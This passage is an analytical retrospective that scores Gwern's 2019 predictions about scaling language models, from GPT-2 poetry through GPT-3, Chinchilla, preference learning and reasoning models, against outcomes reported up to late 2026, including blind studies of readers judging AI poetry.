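Gwern's reply to the critics relied mainly on their record. Years earlier, they had said that "mere size and compute would break down", forcing researchers to use more elegant methods such as Bayesian program synthesis, which searches for short programs that explain the data. But networks had grown far past that point and kept improving, while the critics, in Gwern's view, changed their standards. This is a good reason to distrust the next confident prediction of a limit, though it doesn't explain how a text predictor would acquire the missing picture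 of the world.

Gwern's explanation of the gap between loss and quality in the December poems suggests that once a model has learned spelling and grammar, any further fall in the loss has to come from the harder tokens that depend on meaning. Only training a larger model could show whether it would learn to predict them. The critics were no more exact than Gwern, since an "entirely new approach" could still be necessary at any model size and after any number of successes.

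### Which statements events could disprove

| Statement | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could afford GPT-2 at 100 times the scale | February 2019 | A bill larger than that for OpenAI Five |
| Models can grow much further before the gains stop | Probably March 2019 | A much larger model, well trained, that is no better than GPT-2-1.5b |
| Poems from a model 1,000 times bigger would be a "staggering" leap | Probably March 2019 | Such a model writing verse little better than the smallest GPT-2's |
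| Longer memory, more data, search and preference learning would each help substantially | 2019, partly late in the year or after | A fair trial of any one of them with little gain |
| Poetry after "another 4 years" will be exciting to see | February or March 2019 | Almost nothing, though stagnation until 2023 would disappoint |
| Very large networks trained on varied tasks can reach general intelligence | About the end of 2019 | No single failure, because the thesis sets no size or deadline |

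In most of these claims, Gwern predicted better results if someone built the larger model or added the improvement. Whether anyone would do so depended on money and willingness. Gwern estimated the cost and reported Brockman's intentions, but did not predict that OpenAI would build a model 100 or 1,000 times bigger, or say when it might.

Gwern attached no probabilities to these forecasts and gave no date for general intelligence. Gwern came closest to a probability in the undated draft, recalling a gradual recognition of a "nontrivial possibility" that networks of this general kind, with further changes and combined with learning from rewards, would keep scaling to human-level abilities. That is much weaker than the review's statement that the thesis looked more correct every year.

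## How the forecasts fared against GPT-3 and later models

Most of the 2019 statements held up, some of them for reasons Gwern had not given.

| 2019 statement | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could afford GPT-2 at 100 times the scale | GPT-3 was about 117 times as large and cost about $5 million to train | Right |
| Models can grow much further before the gains stop | GPT-3 stayed on the expected curve | Right, though Gwern had begun to doubt it |
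| Poems from a model 1,000 times bigger would be a "staggering" leap | GPT-3 matched the fine-tuned poems without fine-tuning | Probably right, with Gwern as the judge |
| Longer memory would help | Context windows grew about a thousandfold | Right in general, untested for poems |
| More data would help | Data proved about as important as size | Right, and understated |
| Preference learning should yield excellent poems | It yielded chat assistants and, for some years, blander verse | Right about its power, wrong at first about poems |
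| Search would let a model revise | Reasoning models revise in writing before they answer | Right about the aim, wrong about the method |
| Poetry would be exciting after "another 4 years" | GPT-4 came out in March 2023 | Too vague to fail |
| Very large networks trained on varied tasks can reach general intelligence | Models now prove famous conjectures | More plausible, still open |

### GPT-3 and the forecasts about size

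OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the same ratio. On the poetry page Gwern writes "166× more", probably a slip for 116, since 117 times as many is 116 times more. GPT-3 was about 1,400 times as large as the smallest GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters. It was therefore larger than the imagined "GPT-2-enormous" if Gwern was counting from the smallest model, but only about an eighth of that size if Gwern was counting from the full GPT-2.

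GPT-3 wrote poems without any fine-tuning, and Gwern judged its randomly sampled poems at least as good as those of the fine-tuned GPT-2-1.5b. That is a large change from the smallest GPT-2, which easily lapsed into prose after an opening line. But Gwern knew which model had written each poem, and GPT-3 was not only larger. OpenAI had also added much more web text and 57 billion words from two collections of books to the training data, so GPT-3 had probably seen far more verse.

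The cost estimate was also close. The computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, compared with the $4.3 million implied by Gwern's February 2019 figures. The match is partly luck, because GPT-3 also had a much larger dataset.

Gwern had been less confident than the 2019 statements suggest. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits to having expected "closer to 100b parameters" and to having thought the scaling curves "had started to bend", so that growth beyond that size might be hard to justify. Two of the models behind this doubt, Google's Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out in early 2020, so the doubt probably set in after the confident review of 2019. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted numerically that this would happen where it did.

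The curve in question relates the loss to the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's version for GPT-3 was

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is measured in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine doing a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Under this formula, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 10%. A bending curve would have meant smaller returns than that, and GPT-3 showed no sign of them.

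Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this mixes two scales. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the formula for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms, which put GPT-2 at 2.30. The loss had therefore fallen by about a quarter. Gwern then calculated that a thousand times more computation would lower it to 1.24, asked what new abilities that would bring, and answered "I don't know." On the corrected figures, this further fall of 28% would be about as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

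### Few-shot learning

Few-shot learning was a bigger surprise than GPT-3's size because no loss curve had predicted it. In 2019 Gwern had spent days training GPT-2 to write verse. With just a few examples in its prompt and no change to its parameters, GPT-3 could translate, do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern thought the usual benchmark scores, including LAMBADA's, gave no indication of how inventive and flexible the model was.

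In *2019 News*, a review of the year, Gwern had partly anticipated this but expected the ability to arise "purely from the ultimate reward signals". GPT-3 was instead trained only to predict the next token of text.

Gwern's explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* keeps part of the earlier idea. Text from the Internet contains so many small problems that predicting it amounts to practising many tasks. A network can memorise a few sums, but not every sum on the web, so at some point learning to add becomes the more efficient way to predict them. Across thousands of slightly different tasks, the same pressure favours a general method for learning new ones. The review was therefore right about the ability and the importance of variety, but wrong about the source of the training signal.

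### Memory and data

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, twice as many as GPT-2's, and by 2024 Google was offering a model that accepted a million. The old limit probably mattered less for poetry than Gwern thought. Most short poems fit easily into 1,024 tokens, and much of the trouble in 2019 came from training on book-length streams, a problem that Presser's reformatting eased. The window became more important because it holds a few-shot model's instructions and examples, a reason Gwern had not listed. OpenAI typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved examples at a time.

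Gwern's 2019 list put model size first and data further down. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the field had made its models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Training each took about the same amount of computation. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, more than ten times what it was trained on.

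Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With a hundred times GPT-2's computation, the best model would then have ten times the parameters, or about 15 billion, and train on ten times the text. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern accepted the result and predicted that parameter counts would stop growing. He expected Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, to remain the largest model that uses all its parameters on every token. This was a change from 2019, when "bigger" had mostly meant more parameters.

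### Preference learning and the four years

Preference learning had its greatest success outside poetry. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Gwern was much better at predicting what networks could do than what companies would do with them. Six months before ChatGPT's release, Gwern had predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. In a note later added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern called this "the most important wrong prediction" in the piece. In 2020 Gwern had also thought that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race.

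For poems, preference learning at first did nearly the opposite of what Gwern had hoped. In a later page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern writes that it causes a severe loss of diversity and creativity, so that outputs begin to sound the same and some models will not write unrhymed verse. Melanie Walsh, Anna Preus and Elizabeth Gronski compared several thousand poems and found rhyme in around 90% of those by language models and 65% of those by people.

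The repeated rounds of comparison in the 2019 plan would probably not have caught this. A reader choosing between two poems may reasonably prefer the tidy, rhyming one each time, because they can't see how many others are like it. Training then amplifies this mild preference until the model almost always writes tidy, rhyming poems.

The forecast of "another 4 years" is hard to score. Counting from February or March 2019, the period ended almost exactly when OpenAI released GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 was far more capable than any model Gwern had used for verse. But according to Gwern's later account, machine poetry was then in a slump that lasted until late 2024 or 2025, when reasoning models helped to end it.

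### Search and reasoning

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write long working notes before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding notes that lead to good answers. In 2019 Gwern had wanted a tree search to let GPT-2 revise its text, because it could not take back a word once it had written it. A reasoning model still cannot, but it can draft a line in its notes, reject it and try another, usually without a separate program to manage the branches.

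Gwern came closer to predicting how progress would happen in 2022. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* names mathematics as a possible surprise of the next two years, because language models could now write code and reason step by step, and tree search and growing computing power would help. The largest results took longer than that, but the factors it listed were mostly right.

### What readers made of the poems

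Since 2019 several groups have asked readers to judge poems without knowing the author, which nobody did for Gwern's poems. The newest experiment, *Beauty Is Human* (October 2026), used only ten poems, so its results depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Participants who were told nothing about the authors identified the source correctly 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They judged the AI poems to be human work 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the human poems. They also liked the AI poems better, rating them 5.30 out of seven against 4.18 for the human ones.

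The other studies of 2026 agree that readers cannot tell:

- In July, *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* reported on 16 readers who knew English poetry and who judged 240 AI poems and 80 human ones. They recognised 45.4% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. Someone who had answered "AI" every time would have been right on 75% of the poems.
- In April, *Who Wrote This Line?* tested four people on 600 classical Chinese poems each. They had studied such poetry for more than ten years at school, though none was a professional poet, and they did badly.
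- In February, *Creating a digital poet* gave 50 humanities students and graduates six poems each, half of them by a model that had been through a poetry workshop. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. With 150 judgements of each kind, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

These results are weaker evidence of progress since 2019 than they seem. Readers could not reliably spot GPT-2 either, so their failure to spot a 2026 model does not measure how much it improved on GPT-2. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a Czech study, describes a German experiment from 2022 in which people judged whether GPT-2 or a person had written each of 18 continuations of poems. Their accuracy was low, and they were overconfident.

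A change in what readers like would be better evidence. *Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which people preferred human poems whether or not they knew the source. By October 2026 the preference had reversed, at least for those ten poems. The reason may be less flattering, since the same summary includes Porter and Machery's 2024 finding that non-experts often mistook GPT-3.5's poems for human ones because they were simpler and easier to understand. That simplicity is close to the blandness Gwern complains of, so readers could rate a poem more highly even if it was worse by Gwern's standards.

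Readers' expectations also distort the ratings, as the disguised Tennyson had suggested in 2019. In *Beauty Is Human*, people rated the poems 0.81 points higher when told they were by named poets than when told they were by an AI program. That is most of the 1.12-point gap between the AI and human poems.

### The sceptical reading in 2026

Even after GPT-3, some people doubted that larger models would bring much improvement. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a forum post, extrapolated GPT-3's results on 63 benchmarks across eight model sizes and concluded that about half the skills tested would gain little from larger models. Some of those scores were bound to level off because, as a commenter pointed out, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and GPT-3 was already close to human scores on tests such as LAMBADA.

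The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), made a deeper objection in *larger language models may disappoint you*. It accepts that more computing and data will keep lowering the loss, perhaps as far as it can go, and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities. But it disputes how soon those abilities would arrive, since the useful ones might emerge only with a final, small reduction in loss that no affordable model would reach. Nost thought the main evidence against this view, that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, was poor.

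When a model does better on a prompted task, it may have become better at the task or only better at identifying which task the prompt describes. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tests in OpenAI's paper. So small models might already have had these abilities, with size only making them easier to bring out. Gwern's poems fit this explanation well, since the smallest GPT-2 learned metre after training on enough verse.

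From this, nost predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way GPT-2 was not, that they would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of it. The post dates from July 2021, and nost no longer fully endorsed it by the time it went online that November.

The prediction about reasoning has failed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million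 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It is harder to say whether scaling caused this progress. Claude differs from GPT-2 in more than size. Its developers have added preference learning, reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, and a sceptic can fairly argue that these made the difference. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In September 2026 it calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of the earlier trend. Progress has not levelled off, but the period begins in the month when the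 reasoning model o1 appeared, and the index does not separate the effects of size and method.

An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text. This is more direct evidence against the view that prediction supplies only fluency and later training supplies all the thinking. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because better data and methods also improve pretraining.

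A model's loss is no longer a good summary of what it can do. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's abilities, with perplexity as a possible yardstick, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Gwern had relied on, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction error misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Gwern had met this problem on a small scale in December 2019, when the poems got worse while the loss kept falling.

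The objection that later gains took more than scaling weakens Gwern's simplest claim, that models should be made bigger, more than it weakens the strong connectionist thesis, which had always included rewards, many tasks and several kinds of data. In 2020 *The Scaling Hypothesis* asked whether people would soon be routinely discussing a far larger model trained on text, video and robotics, and learning by reward across thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 Gwern added the answer "Roughly, yes." Such systems resemble the network described in the 2019 review more closely than GPT-3 did. The Riemann proof also depended on Lean, a symbolic system designed by hand, but Lean checked the argument from outside the network. The thesis had ruled out only the need to build such a system into the network.
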